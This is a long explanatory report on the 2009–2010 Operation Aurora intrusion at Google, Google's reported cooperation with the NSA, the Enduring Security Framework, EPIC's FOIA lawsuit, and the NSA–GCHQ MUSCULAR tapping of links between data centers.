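# Google's cooperation with the NSA after Operation Aurora, the MUSCULAR tapping, and what they mean for AI labs

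## What was Operation Aurora, and why would Google turn to the NSA?

In December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had broken into its corporate network and stolen some of its software, an attack now known as Operation Aurora. Google traced the attack to China, announced it in January 2010, and within weeks had the help of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. On October 30, 2013, the Washington Post published leaked NSA documents. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) said the documents suggested that the NSA had secretly broken into the links connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centers. The Post's text, which the website Bilisummaa reposted, named GCHQ as a British partner in the tapping. Google had sought protection from an agency that also turned out to be copying its private traffic. Google's experience is relevant to the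 leading AI companies because they now look to the same agencies for warnings, testing and advice.

The NSA has two missions. Signals intelligence is spying by intercepting communications and data. Information assurance, now usually called cybersecurity, is protecting its own side's systems from intruders. GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is the NSA's British counterpart and close partner. Both can be called home agencies for Google, meaning intelligence or security agencies of a country where the company is based or has major operations. In February 2010, Lauren Weinstein posted a view of the NSA to the Privacy Forum mailing list that fairly represented how informed outsiders saw it. He wrote that its spying side had a documented history of serious abuses, but that the agency was undeniably "the nation's most concentrated resource" on cryptography and on defense against attacks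 of this kind.

### What Google made public

In *A new approach to China* (2010), dated January 12, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that in mid-December the company had detected "a highly sophisticated and targeted attack" on its corporate infrastructure. The attack came from China, and the intruders had taken intellectual property, which he did not describe. He wrote that a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that Google believed the attackers had failed. They had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the creation date, but not the text of any message.

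Drummond also reported that, separately from the first discovery, Google's investigators had found outsiders routinely reading the Gmail of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders had got in without going through Google's network, most likely by tricking the users into giving up their passwords or by planting malicious software on their computers. Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, spoke to one victim, Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Stanford student and Tibetan activist. Google examined her laptop with her permission and found no malware, but confirmed that somebody had entered her account.

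The announcement was also political, because Drummond wrote that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing it. Former executives told Helft and Markoff that the company had clashed with Chinese officials for years, and that in 2008 those officials had asked it to censor the English-language google.com too.

Sources differ on the number of other victims. Drummond wrote of at least twenty other large companies, in finance, technology, media and chemicals among other fields. Google put the number at "more than twenty" US companies in a March follow-up, also titled *A new approach to China* (2010). *McAfee Says Cyber-attack Details Point to IE Security Vulnerability* (Prince, 2010) reports that the security firm iDefense put the figure at 33 besides Google, and independent researchers gave Helft and Markoff a total of at least 34. These last two are probably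 the same count (Google plus 33) and probably both come from the server where the attackers collected what they stole, in which case neither independently confirms the other.

Few of the victims came forward. Adobe acknowledged an attack but did not know whether it was the same one. George Kurtz, chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, took part in the investigation. He later said in an interview, GCN's *How Google attacks changed the security game* (2010), that many of the companies learned from Google that they had been attacked.

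### How the intruders got in

According to the fullest account, an April 2010 New York Times story that the Deccan Herald also carried, the attack on Google began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message received through Microsoft's Messenger program. The link opened a "poisoned" website in the employee's browser. This account rests on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Google's internal inquiry, but it fits what McAfee found at other victims. In a white paper that CRN summarized in its report from the RSA security conference, McAfee described a link that arrived by email or instant message and seemed to come from a trusted source.

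What happened after the click is on firmer ground, because McAfee had samples of the code. McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, posted in the week of Google's announcement, sets out the sequence:

1. The web page ran a piece of JavaScript that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. It was a "zero-day" flaw, one that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix for it.
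2. The exploit made the computer download a program from another site and run it.
3. That program installed a remote-access Trojan, a hidden tool for controlling the machine from outside, and set it to load whenever the computer started.
4. The Trojan contacted a remote server, and from then on the attackers could view, create and change information on the computer.

Microsoft told Prince that the flaw was an invalid pointer reference. Roughly, the browser used a memory address after its original contents were gone, and an attacker who controlled the new contents could run their own code. Versions 6, 7 and 8 of the browser all had the flaw, but the attacks Microsoft had seen targeted version 6, which was already old. Microsoft (2010) confirmed the flaw in an advisory on January 14 and published a fix on January 21, more than a month after Google detected the intrusion.

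For a few days, experts disagreed about how the attackers had delivered the malware. Sources had told iDefense that the attackers emailed PDF attachments, while McAfee found no sign that they had exploited Adobe's PDF reader. A later analysis on a forum of the software company Veritas suggests how both accounts could have arisen. It describes an earlier version of the same Trojan, which antivirus companies call Hydraq, that arrived in a PDF in July 2009. iDefense had noticed the July attacks too. The servers that controlled the malware in July and December had internet addresses only six apart, and iDefense thought it possible that the two attacks were one and that some victims had been compromised since the summer.

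Analysts on the Veritas forum called the malware, Hydraq, a standard back door without the usual tricks for frustrating people who try to take it apart. Kurtz was impressed by how organized the attackers were. They had compiled the malware separately for each company he looked at, and once it was inside, people steered it from keyboards at hours that resembled a working day. The name Aurora also comes from the attackers. Datamation quoted Kurtz as saying that the word was part of a file path on an attacker's own machine and that two of the malicious files still contained it.

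### From one computer to the source code

Almost everything else reported about the intruders' path inside Google comes from the unnamed person in the Deccan Herald text. The intruders went from the employee's computer in China to the machines of a group of software developers at headquarters in Mountain View, California, and from there took control of the repository where the group kept its code. They seemed to know the developers' names beforehand. They also had access to Moma, an internal directory of what each Google employee works on, and may have used it to pick their targets. They copied the code to computers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that knew nothing about it, where the trail ended.

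By this account they took the source code of Gaia, the system that lets a user sign in once and then use nearly all of Google's services. They do not appear to have taken any users' passwords. The worry was subtler than that. Someone who can read the code of a login system may find weaknesses that its own engineers have missed, and someone who can change the code might plant a back door in it. Independent specialists thought the second would have been extremely hard to pull off once Google knew about the theft. Google has never confirmed that Gaia was the target. Its spokesman declined to go beyond the January statement, as Prince (2010), in *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says*, noted at the time. (Some later press accounts have Google admitting to the loss of its search engine's source code. Drummond's post contains no such admission.)

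It is less clear how the intruders got into the repository. Google managed its code with a commercial product called Perforce, which McAfee's researchers examined and found weak. For instance, it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. According to CRN, Kurtz said such flaws had made the attackers' work easy, but the magazine CIO, covering the same research, wrote that they had little to do with the actual attacks. Kurtz's more general point was that companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their source code open to anyone already inside the network.

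Google responded by tightening security at its data centers and on the connections between its services and its users' computers. Within hours of the announcement, it also said it would turn on a new layer of encryption for Gmail. The Deccan Herald text doesn't mention the private links between data centers, which the NSA and GCHQ tapped.

### The database of surveillance orders

In May 2013 the Washington Post reported that the intruders had also reached a database holding years of information about US surveillance orders, which Google had not disclosed (Nakashima, 2013, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*). Like other email providers, Google receives court orders to hand over or monitor suspects' accounts, and it has to keep track of those orders. The database covered thousands of them, from judges around the country. The most sensitive came from the secret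 federal court that approves surveillance of foreign spies, diplomats and suspected terrorists.

A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to learn which of its agents were under suspicion. An agent whose Gmail account was on the list could then destroy evidence, leave the country, or start feeding the Americans false information. Nakashima's sources believed this was the purpose of the breach, though they could not tell how much the intruders had learned.

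Nakashima's account of the database rests on current and former government officials whom outsiders cannot question, and the former officials who described the breach spoke anonymously. Google and the FBI declined to comment. David Aucsmith, a senior Microsoft official, had lent the account some support the month before, when he told a conference that attackers at Microsoft were looking for "the accounts that we had lawful wiretap orders on". He weakened that support after Nakashima asked about it, saying that he had not meant to cite any Microsoft finding. Another Microsoft manager told Fox Business, in *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*, that the Aurora attacks had never breached the company's network. A related rumor in early 2010 held that the attackers had used the system Google built to carry out lawful intercepts. The security expert Bruce Schneier introduced an essay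 with this rumor, but later wrote in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (2010) that it was probably untrue. His doubts do not count directly against Nakashima's report, which concerned access to a record of orders rather than operation of the intercept system.

The same officials said Google told the FBI about the database soon after finding the breach, and the bureau's director, Robert Mueller, briefed President Obama. But they said that when an FBI supervisor who worked on Chinese espionage came to Mountain View to conduct a national security investigation, Google refused him access because it had no guarantees about how far the investigation would go. The company argued for months with the FBI and the Justice Department over whether the bureau could see its technical logs. The FBI eventually assessed the consequences and found no damage to national security.

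If that account is right, Google held off the FBI while it worked with the NSA. A likely reason is that the FBI was investigating a case of its own and was interested in whatever the logs might contain, whereas Google could ask the NSA, in its information assurance role, narrower questions about the attackers and Google's own defenses. None of the officials gave this as Google's reasoning, however.

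### The server in Taiwan

Google had by then done some intelligence work of its own. In *Google's secret NSA alliance* (2014), a Salon excerpt from his book *@War*, the journalist Shane Harris writes that the company wanted concrete evidence to show the US authorities, so its engineers followed the stolen data to a server in Taiwan. "Google broke in to the server," a former senior intelligence official, whom Harris does not name, told him. Harris adds that it remains unclear how Google's investigators got in.

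The story predates his book and does not rest on the official alone. Two days after Google's announcement, The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) reported that Google had gained access to a suspect computer in Taiwan and found traces of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. The source was a government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. The reporters also interviewed Google engineers, who conceded that even taking over the Taiwan server had not given them proof of who was responsible. Damian Menscher, a Google security engineer, objected in a mailing-list post, *Anyone see a game changer here?* (2010), to people treating leaks from those "tangential to an investigation" as fact. He did not deny the story, and Google never published its own version. Google probably did see inside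 the server, but how it did so is unknown.

The official told Harris that the decision carried legal risk. Harris compared Google to a homeowner who follows a burglar back to the burglar's house, and thought it would have crossed a line only by removing or deleting data. The security researcher Gadi Evron, whom Menscher was answering, applauded the idea of hacking the server but thought it was illegal. A company facing that risk has some reason to want the government on its side, although nobody has reported that this influenced Google.

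The evidence from Taiwan pointed to mainland China but did not show that the Chinese government was responsible. Google's engineers told the Times that they doubted a private group could have carried out such a broad and well-organized attack. James Lewis, a Washington security analyst who had advised the White House, thought the government in Beijing had been caught in the act, but said of the evidence: "Would it hold up in court? No." Outside analysts had little more evidence. The best clue in Sophos' *Operation Aurora* is an unusual error-checking routine in Hydraq. The routine's source code turned up almost exclusively on Chinese-language websites, which suggests that the programmer read Chinese but does not show who employed him. The Chinese government denied involvement. Later in 2010 a leaked US diplomatic cable blamed it, but a Google spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Chinese Government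 Ordered Hack on Google Servers* still would not speculate about who was responsible.

### What Google could not find out alone

By January 2010, Google knew its own network well and had glimpsed what the attackers did elsewhere, but it knew almost nothing about their history. It needed to find out whether the group had attacked others before, what tools it had used, and whether it had other ways in if Google closed the hole in the browser.

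The security industry could not say much about that, because antivirus companies learn to recognize attacks from samples that victims send in. They look for a signature, a telltale pattern such as a stretch of code or the address of a control server. Attackers who write their own code and use it on a few chosen targets leave very few samples. Sophos believed that parts of the Aurora code dated from May 2006 and had escaped detection since then for this reason. Governments had more experience with such attackers. Kurtz said they had been dealing with them for a long time, and that Aurora was new in that a suspected government was attacking companies. An agency that defends military networks would be expected to hold traces of earlier intrusions that it could compare with what Google had found.

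Later work by the security firm Symantec shows the value of such a comparison. Gavin O'Gorman and Geoff McDonald spent years following the group behind Hydraq and published their results as *The Elderwood Project* in 2012. They connected attacks that had looked separate by finding, for example, trojans that disguised their code in the same way or received commands from the same servers. They attributed eight zero-day flaws to the group, including Aurora's. By their count, only about eight serious zero-days were used by anyone in all of 2011. They concluded that only a large criminal organization, a state, or attackers with a state's support could have the resources. Some of the links were weaker than others, and they acknowledged that they had not conclusively tied the 2012 attacks to those of 2011. MITRE's *Elderwood* (2018), an entry in a widely used catalog of hacking groups, lists the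 group as a suspected Chinese espionage group.

A patch is a reasonable answer to an attacker with one zero-day, but an attacker who can produce a new one every few months will get in again. The company therefore has to build its network so that a single infected computer does not lead to the source code. In January 2010 Google had seen one of the eight zero-days. Symantec's work shows that a private firm, not just an intelligence agency, could piece together the rest, but it took more than two years and required many victims to study.

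The NSA could also draw on its spying, a source of knowledge that no security firm could lawfully match. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, told Nakashima that the best tool of counterintelligence is offensive, "penetrating the other service". He was explaining why Chinese spies would want Google's database, but the same reasoning applies to the NSA's spying on foreign hackers. An agency that intercepts attackers' communications may learn who they are and whom they plan to attack next, before any victim has a trace to examine. Google could therefore hardly have had the protective help it wanted without relying on the agency's spying. Officials told Harris, in a passage that Techdirt's *New Book Reveals Significant Cybersecurity Information Sharing Between Tech Companies And NSA* quotes, that the NSA offered what it knew about foreign hackers in exchange for information about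 traffic on Google's networks. Even so, the agency could not promise certainty. The Times noted that the NSA had struggled for years to establish who was behind attacks.

Google also wanted an assessment of its own defenses. According to Truthdig's *Google Calls the Dreaded NSA for Tech Support*, the Washington Post reported in early 2010 that the arrangement would help the company understand both the attack and how well it was protected. The NSA's experience breaking into networks makes it a good judge of their security. But in assessing a network, the agency also learns where it is weak, which is why Techdirt argued that the government should separate the NSA's protective work from its surveillance.

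Hiring a private firm instead might still have involved the government. Mandiant, a security company that investigated intrusions for companies, shared what it had learned with the government after the Google breach, according to Harris.

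## What did Google and the NSA agree to share?

Three weeks after Google's announcement, Nakashima (2010), in *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, reported in the Washington Post that Google had approached the NSA shortly after the attack. The two were working out an agreement for the NSA to help Google analyze the intrusion and better defend itself against future ones. Neither would comment. Drummond's January post had mentioned only that Google was "working with the relevant U.S. authorities", and neither side has published the text of an agreement. Public accounts of the terms come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters that winter, or to Harris for his book four years later.

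### What each side would provide

According to Nakashima's sources, most of the help went to Google. The NSA would look for vulnerabilities in hardware and software so that Google could tell whether it was putting the right defenses in place. It would also assess how sophisticated the attackers were and explain how they were getting in, partly by using signatures it had collected from earlier attacks. In return, Google might share the types of malicious code it had found. A news report from the same month, reposted in a forum thread called *Google's new mandatory privacy rules*, adds network configurations, apparently Google's own, to what the company might share. Those would be more sensitive than malware samples because they would reveal how its systems were set up.

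A senior defense official would neither confirm nor deny any deal. He told Nakashima that if a company came to him for help, he would first ask what it knew about events inside its system, which weaknesses it thought the attackers had used, and what the attackers had done.

Her sources also said that under the deal the NSA would not view users' searches or email accounts, and Google would not share proprietary data, including data about what the attackers had taken, which might alarm shareholders. The New York Times' *Google Asks Spy Agency for Help With Inquiry Into Cyberattacks* (2010) also reported that the NSA would have no access to information belonging to Google's users. These assurances came from people close to a deal that both sides wanted to sound harmless. They are still plausible, because working out how an intruder got in mostly requires the malware and the technical logs, not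 the contents of people's email.

The accounts disagree on several points, including whether an agreement was ever finished. According to the Wall Street Journal, as the forum text summarizes it, the NSA's general counsel began drafting an agreement on the day of Google's announcement and the two sides completed it within 24 hours. Nakashima wrote three weeks later that the deal was "still being finalized" and that its sensitivity was slowing it down. These accounts could both be right if Google first gave the NSA quick, narrow permission to examine some of the data about the intrusion, and the two sides then spent longer negotiating something broader. The Journal described the early sharing as limited, which fits this explanation. No one has reported that a broader agreement was signed, although Harris later wrote as if a single agreement had been in force.

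It is also unclear when Google first approached the NSA. Fox News, in a shortened version of the Journal's story, cited a person familiar with the investigation who said NSA officials had heard only rumors of the attack before Google announced it. If that is right, Google investigated for about a month without the agency, and "shortly after the attacks" means shortly after the announcement.

The Journal reported that most of what Google shared concerned the nature of the data the intruders had taken, which is close to what Nakashima's sources said Google would withhold. Google may have described the kind of data taken without handing over a copy, but that is a guess.

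The accounts also disagree about what the work was for. Nakashima's sources said the aim was better defense, because identifying an attacker afterward is nearly impossible. The Times wrote that Google may have hoped to learn more about who the attackers were, and Harris wrote that the agreement let the NSA analyze past intrusions to trace them to their source.

The widest gap is over the "information about traffic" that Google, in Harris's account, was to trade for intelligence on hackers. His wording could mean either a list of the servers the malware had contacted or a continuing supply of records showing which computers connected to Google and when, including those of people reading their Gmail. A list of servers would fit easily with the assurances about users' data, but continuing connection records would be hard to reconcile with them. Techdirt, discussing Harris's book, took the arrangement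 to be about finding security holes and distinguished it from PRISM, the program under which the NSA obtains account data from US companies by legal order.

An NSA spokeswoman said at the time that the agency works with commercial partners to ensure "the availability of secure tailored solutions" for its defense and national security customers. This was probably stock wording, since the NSA used almost the same sentence a month later in a letter turning down a request for records, and it is poor evidence about what the agency did with Google. The spokeswoman was also describing the information assurance mission, so Harris's inference that "tailored solutions" implied something custom-built to help the agency gather intelligence looks weak.

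Nakashima wrote that Silicon Valley firms had for a decade been quietly going to the NSA for advice on protecting their networks. Lewis, the Washington security analyst, told The New York Times that it was not unusual for people to ask the agency to "take a look at my code". But the agreement would have been Google's first formal information-sharing relationship with the NSA. In 2008 the company said it had taken no part in the agency's Terrorist Surveillance Program, which intercepted communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks.

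The Times also concluded, without citing a source, that Google chose the NSA to keep its services from being regulated as "critical infrastructure". The NSA has no authority to investigate crimes inside the United States, whereas the Department of Homeland Security does.

### A research agreement

A person briefed on the relationship told the Times that it took the form of a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard type of contract. The Times traced the legal basis for these agreements to a 1986 act, and Harris traced it to a 1980 act that the 1986 one amended. The law was meant to help companies bring technology from government laboratories to market.

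The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* (2011) defines a cooperative research and development agreement as one between one or more federal laboratories and one or more outside parties to carry out "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. Both sides can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the outside party can contribute money. The definition excludes procurement contracts, in which the government buys goods or services.

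Much of the section deals with inventions. A company normally owns what its employees invent, and the government gets a permanent free license to use it. If a government employee makes the invention, the company must have the option of an exclusive license in an agreed field. These terms have little to do with recovering from a break-in, and Harris could not say what, if anything, Google and the NSA had built together.

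The confidentiality rules may explain the choice better. The agency must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it obtains from the company. It can also withhold comparable information from the joint work for up to five years, even from requesters under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records. A company that had just lost source code would want both protections. The form also gave government specialists a ready-made basis for working alongside Google's engineers without payment. Nobody involved has confirmed these reasons.

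These rules protect the company from disclosure to others, but they don't limit how the agency uses what it learns. Harris wrote that under such an agreement the government can use any information the collaboration generates. That would include any weaknesses the NSA found if it assessed Google's systems. To keep those findings from the agency's spying side, a company would have to write that restriction into the contract, and no reporter has described such a term.

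The type of agreement also doesn't show how users' data was handled, because the section contains no rules about customers' communications. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a privacy group, told Nakashima that other laws already allowed companies to share information with the government to protect their own rights and property. So the reported exclusion of searches and email would have come from the contract, privacy law, or Google's own policies. Only the agreement's text could show how firmly that exclusion bound the NSA.

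### The Enduring Security Framework

Google and the NSA also worked together in the Enduring Security Framework, a better-documented forum where government officials and technology companies deal with security threats that are usually classified. The Enduring Security Framework (2024) dates its founding to 2009, so the forum is older than Google's request for help. The best description of how it operated comes from two email exchanges that the NSA released under FOIA. One is between General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, and Google's cofounder Sergey Brin. In the other, Alexander and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, discuss a meeting (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012).

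Alexander told Schmidt that the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security had launched the framework with 18 US chief executives to handle problems "that couldn't be solved by individual actors alone". A few companies would first work with the government on one threat until they agreed on a fix. The NSA would then invite the chief executives to a classified briefing on the threat and ask them to commit their companies to the fix.

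His example was the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had been the main companies in an 18-month effort to secure it on business machines. Harris describes a 2010 session, probably an early stage of the same project, at which agency officials told executives about a flaw in this kind of software that could let a hacker turn a computer "into a brick". The computer makers' chief executives already knew about the flaw, but after the session they ordered their companies to fix it. If Harris is right, the NSA mainly gave them a reason to treat the flaw as urgent.

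At least some of the results became public. A commenter called Philip wrote under a Schneier blog post about the emails that he had attended the BIOS meetings for industry, and that they led to a publication by NIST, the US standards agency, on measuring BIOS security. He said he had thought at the time that the fear of widespread tampering was overblown. There is no way to check who he was, but his account fits Alexander's.

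Harris reports that from 2008 the NSA gave executives temporary security clearances, some valid for a single day, so they could hear classified intelligence about threats to business. They had to sign a promise not to disclose anything they learned. A telecommunications executive who had attended several briefings said the officials made it plain that breaking the promise meant prison. An executive who ordered a change because of a briefing would presumably have had trouble explaining the reason to the engineers who had to make it.

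Google was an active member by 2011. On December 23 of that year, Alexander thanked Brin for his team's participation and said he appreciated the work of Vint Cerf, Google's "chief Internet evangelist"; Eric Grosse, who ran security engineering; and Adrian Ludwig, the lead engineer for Android security. He called Brin "a key member of the Defense Industrial Base" and said he looked forward to seeing him at a steering group meeting on January 19, which would set the framework's goals for 2012. Brin replied on January 13 that he was looking forward to it too.

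The phrase "defense industrial base" usually refers to companies that supply the military, and most people did not think of Google as one. Alexander did not explain the phrase, but he may have been using an administrative label. NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* lists the defense industrial base as one of three sectors from which the forum takes its members, along with information technology and communications. Government offices also used Google's applications, so an agency charged with protecting government systems would have had a direct interest in their security.

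In the second exchange, on June 28, 2012, Alexander wrote that the framework had turned to mobile devices about six months earlier and that a group made up mainly of Google, Apple and Microsoft had recently agreed on core security principles. He invited Schmidt to a four-hour meeting on August 8, in a secure facility near the San Jose airport, which would include a classified threat briefing. He wrote that Google's part in refining, engineering and deploying the solutions would be "essential". Brin had attended earlier sessions but could not make this one. Schmidt replied the same morning that he would probably be on the East Coast that week and would love to see Alexander another time.

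The framework continued after both men left those jobs. CISA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* describes it as led jointly by the NSA and CISA, the civilian agency for cybersecurity, with the NSA as its executive secretariat. Both agencies' pages place the ESF under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The council let officials and companies confer without following the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings. The Department of Homeland Security canceled the council in March 2025, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes this as the end of the legal framework for confidential coordination between government and companies on infrastructure. In 2026 the department set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI. ExecutiveGov reports that it is authorized for an initial two years,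 which the secretary of homeland security may extend.

### How much the emails reveal

Leopold (2014) published the emails in *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA*, an article for Al Jazeera America. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had already leaked documents exposing much of the agency's surveillance, and technology executives had responded that they cooperated only when a court compelled them. Leopold thought the emails suggested "a far cozier working relationship" than those executives had implied, and that some of the cooperation had come without pressure.

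Schneier was less impressed. Schneier (2014), in *Correspondence Between the NSA and Google Leaked*, wrote that there were "no smoking guns" in the emails and that Al Jazeera had made too much of them, though they did show a closer relationship than either side had admitted to before. (He first thought that someone had leaked them, and corrected himself the same day.)

Schneier's reading fits the emails better. The executives' denials after Snowden were mostly about handing over users' communications, while the emails are about securing computers and phones and mention no user data. A company can voluntarily help with security and still refuse to hand over communications without a court order. The friendly tone is weak evidence, since people who want something from each other often write friendly emails. Brin also took three weeks to reply to Alexander, though Leopold's article makes the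 exchange look faster by dating Alexander's message January 13 and Brin's reply the following day.

Leopold was right, however, that the public had known very little about this work. Jennifer Granick, then at Stanford Law School, told him that sharing information between industry and government was "absolutely essential", but that it had been happening informally because there was no transparent, established way to do it. A Google representative confirmed to him that the company always talks to experts, including some in the US government, to protect its users from attacks, and said this was "why Sergey attended this NSA conference".

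The emails mention neither the 2010 agreement nor the intrusion. They show that Google's senior security engineers were working with the NSA two years later, but not whether that work grew out of that agreement.

### EPIC v. NSA

One group tried to get the 2010 records themselves. On the day Nakashima's article appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sent the NSA a request under FOIA. Schneier (2010), in *World's Largest Data Collector Teams Up With World's Largest Data Collector*, hoped it would succeed, "because otherwise we have no idea what's actually going on". The court file, EPIC's *Joint Appendix*, includes the request, which covered three categories of records:

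1. All records of an agreement or similar basis for collaboration between the NSA and Google on cybersecurity, whether final or draft.
2. All records of communication between the two about Gmail, including Google's decision not to encrypt messages routinely before January 13, 2010.
3. All records of communications about the NSA's role in Google's decision not to encrypt other online services, such as Google Docs, routinely.

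The second and third categories grew out of EPIC's March 2009 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that Google left such data unencrypted by default. In its later court complaint, EPIC noted that Google began encrypting Gmail by default only after the attack, but gave no evidence that the NSA had influenced the company's earlier choice.

On March 10 the NSA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having a relationship with Google on these matters. Lawyers call this a Glomar response because the CIA once refused to say whether it had certain records about the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the US government built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine and disguised as a mining vessel. Unlike an ordinary refusal, a Glomar response doesn't reveal whether there is anything to withhold. An agency may use it only when the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure.

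The NSA relied on Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, under which no law requires it to disclose its organization, its functions or "any information with respect to the activities thereof". EPIC appealed to the agency and, after getting no answer by the legal deadline, sued in September 2010.

The NSA's only evidence was a sworn statement by Diane Janosek, its deputy associate director for policy and records. She wrote that the government systems the NSA protects run largely on commercial technology, so the agency looks for weaknesses in products the government buys and may act on those it finds dangerous. If the NSA confirmed or denied having records about Google's security, she argued, it would reveal whether it had judged a problem at Google serious enough to threaten the government. Either answer could alert adversaries to the agency's priorities and countermeasures.

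The agency's lawyers went further in their brief, writing that the NSA would enter into an agreement with Google only if it had determined that a vulnerability posed potential harm to US government systems. On that account, the agency helps a company to protect the government, and any benefit to the company's other customers is a by-product. Nakashima's sources had described a broader purpose, defending Google "and its users."

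EPIC objected that Janosek's statement was vague. It also argued that the NSA could not know that every record was exempt because, as Janosek acknowledged, the agency had not searched for any. An unsolicited email from Google about Gmail, for example, might reveal a lot about Google and almost nothing about the NSA. EPIC also pointed out that newspapers had already reported the relationship.

The NSA won in both courts. In the district court, Judge Leon held in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2011) that the relationship itself deserved protection, as well as the content of the records. The agency had also argued that revealing a relationship with Google could discourage other companies from working with the NSA or reporting their own problems, which Leon called "a serious concern".

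The appeals court agreed in May 2012. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (Brown, 2012) held that a relationship between the NSA and any private company "certainly constitutes an 'activity'" under Section 6. Google's unsolicited emails to the agency were covered too, because it made no difference who had made contact first. The NSA did not have to show that disclosure would do harm, because Congress had already made that judgment when it passed the law. An agency's explanation only has to appear logical or plausible, and a search for the records would have been "meaningless" and costly. The newspaper reports did not waive the NSA's protection, because only official acknowledgment by the agency could do that. The same rule excluded the views of Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, who had written in the Post that collaboration with companies like Google was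 "inevitable".

Judge Brown then added a practical reason. If companies knew that a FOIA request could expose any approach they made to the NSA, "they might hesitate or decline to contact the agency", and its protective work would suffer. This is plausible. Fox News had reported in 2010 that companies were wary of working with the NSA after the debate over domestic surveillance, because customers might stop trusting them. But the court cited no evidence, and Google's behavior suggests otherwise. Its approach to the agency was front-page news in February 2010, and its engineers were working in the Enduring Security Framework the following year. Google was a large company that already had a good reason to cooperate, though, so its example doesn't prove much about other companies, and a smaller firm might well have stayed away. The legal result would have been the same without this argument,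 since Section 6 requires no showing of harm.

### What outsiders cannot check

EPIC (2012) complained that the court had upheld the NSA's silence even though the national media had widely reported the collaboration. That silence neither confirms nor refutes the reports, and the judges did not decide whether an agreement existed. They saw Janosek's statement but no records, because the NSA had not searched for any.

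Outsiders therefore can't establish whether Google and the NSA ever signed the broader agreement that Nakashima described, or how long any arrangement lasted. They can't tell whether the exclusion of users' email and searches was a binding term or only something that people close to the deal told reporters. They also don't know what "information about traffic" meant, or who inside the NSA could read an assessment of Google's weaknesses, if the agency made one.

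If the arrangement was a cooperative research and development agreement, the NSA should have a record of it, because the statute requires agencies to record every such agreement. The statute's special protection for research results lasts at most five years and would have expired long ago, but Section 6 has no time limit.

Section 6 also leaves the agency free to release what it chooses. After the courts ruled that the NSA did not have to admit to any relationship with Google, the agency published Alexander's emails to Brin and Schmidt, which named Google engineers and half a dozen other companies. The public record of the cooperation therefore contains what the NSA was willing to release. Google may have its own copy of the 2010 agreement. Section 6 does not stop a company from publishing such a copy, but the agreement itself or the rules on classified information might.

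## How did the NSA and GCHQ read traffic between Google's data centers?

The public record of the tapping consists mostly of slides, weekly notes and internal wiki pages that Snowden leaked to journalists. They name the joint NSA and GCHQ program, MUSCULAR, and give some details of how it tapped Google's and Yahoo's cables. The data crossed those cables unencrypted, so the agencies did not need to break any encryption.

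### Why whole mailboxes were on the move

A company with hundreds of millions of users stores copies of each person's email in several data centers. If it used only one building, a fire or a power failure could wipe out people's accounts, and users on the other side of the world would wait longer for every message. The company keeps updating the copies so that they match.

Ashkan Soltani, a technology researcher who co-wrote the Washington Post's article on MUSCULAR, later explained the process to a court. Soltani (2018), in *Declaration of Ashkan Soltani*, gave unpaid expert evidence for people who were suing the NSA, and drew on a paper that Google had published in 2012 about a database called Spanner. Spanner cuts stored data into segments called shards and moves them between computers, and even between data centers, to spread the load or to work around failures. A shard can be much larger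 than a packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. It may hold an entire email or chat, and someone who intercepted several shards could put together a message that was split among them. Google had about 15 data centers by then, in North and South America, Europe and Asia. (The leaked slides name an older Google database, Bigtable, so Spanner may not have handled all of the traffic that the agencies saw. The reasons for copying data were the same.)

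An email could therefore cross an ocean even if no one had sent it. Soltani pointed out that even an unsent draft may exist on several machines. Post reporter Barton Gellman, who wrote the MUSCULAR article with Soltani, told PBS NewsHour that a person in Boise might log on to a server in Finland that was getting its data from a data center in South America.

Yahoo sometimes sent a user's whole email archive, including years of messages and attachments, from one data center to another, according to *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013). A tap between data centers can therefore catch emails written long before it began, as well as what people send and read while it is running, which a tap on an ordinary internet line would also catch.

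### Where the encryption stopped

Google protected its data centers with heat-sensitive cameras, round-the-clock guards and biometric checks, and relied on private cables to protect the traffic between them. Google and Yahoo had each reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of optical fiber for their exclusive use, and insiders told Gellman and Soltani that the companies had reason to think these networks were safe. The digital rights group EFF thought this was probably why they had left the data unencrypted.

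But a private link is private only in that no other customer uses it. The fiber still runs for long distances outside the company's property, often through cables and buildings that a telecommunications company operates. *N.S.A. Said to Tap Google and Yahoo Abroad* (Savage, Miller and Perlroth, 2013) cites three people briefed on Google's security, who said its security executives suspected that outsiders such as governments could tap the cables but had no hard evidence that anyone was doing it.

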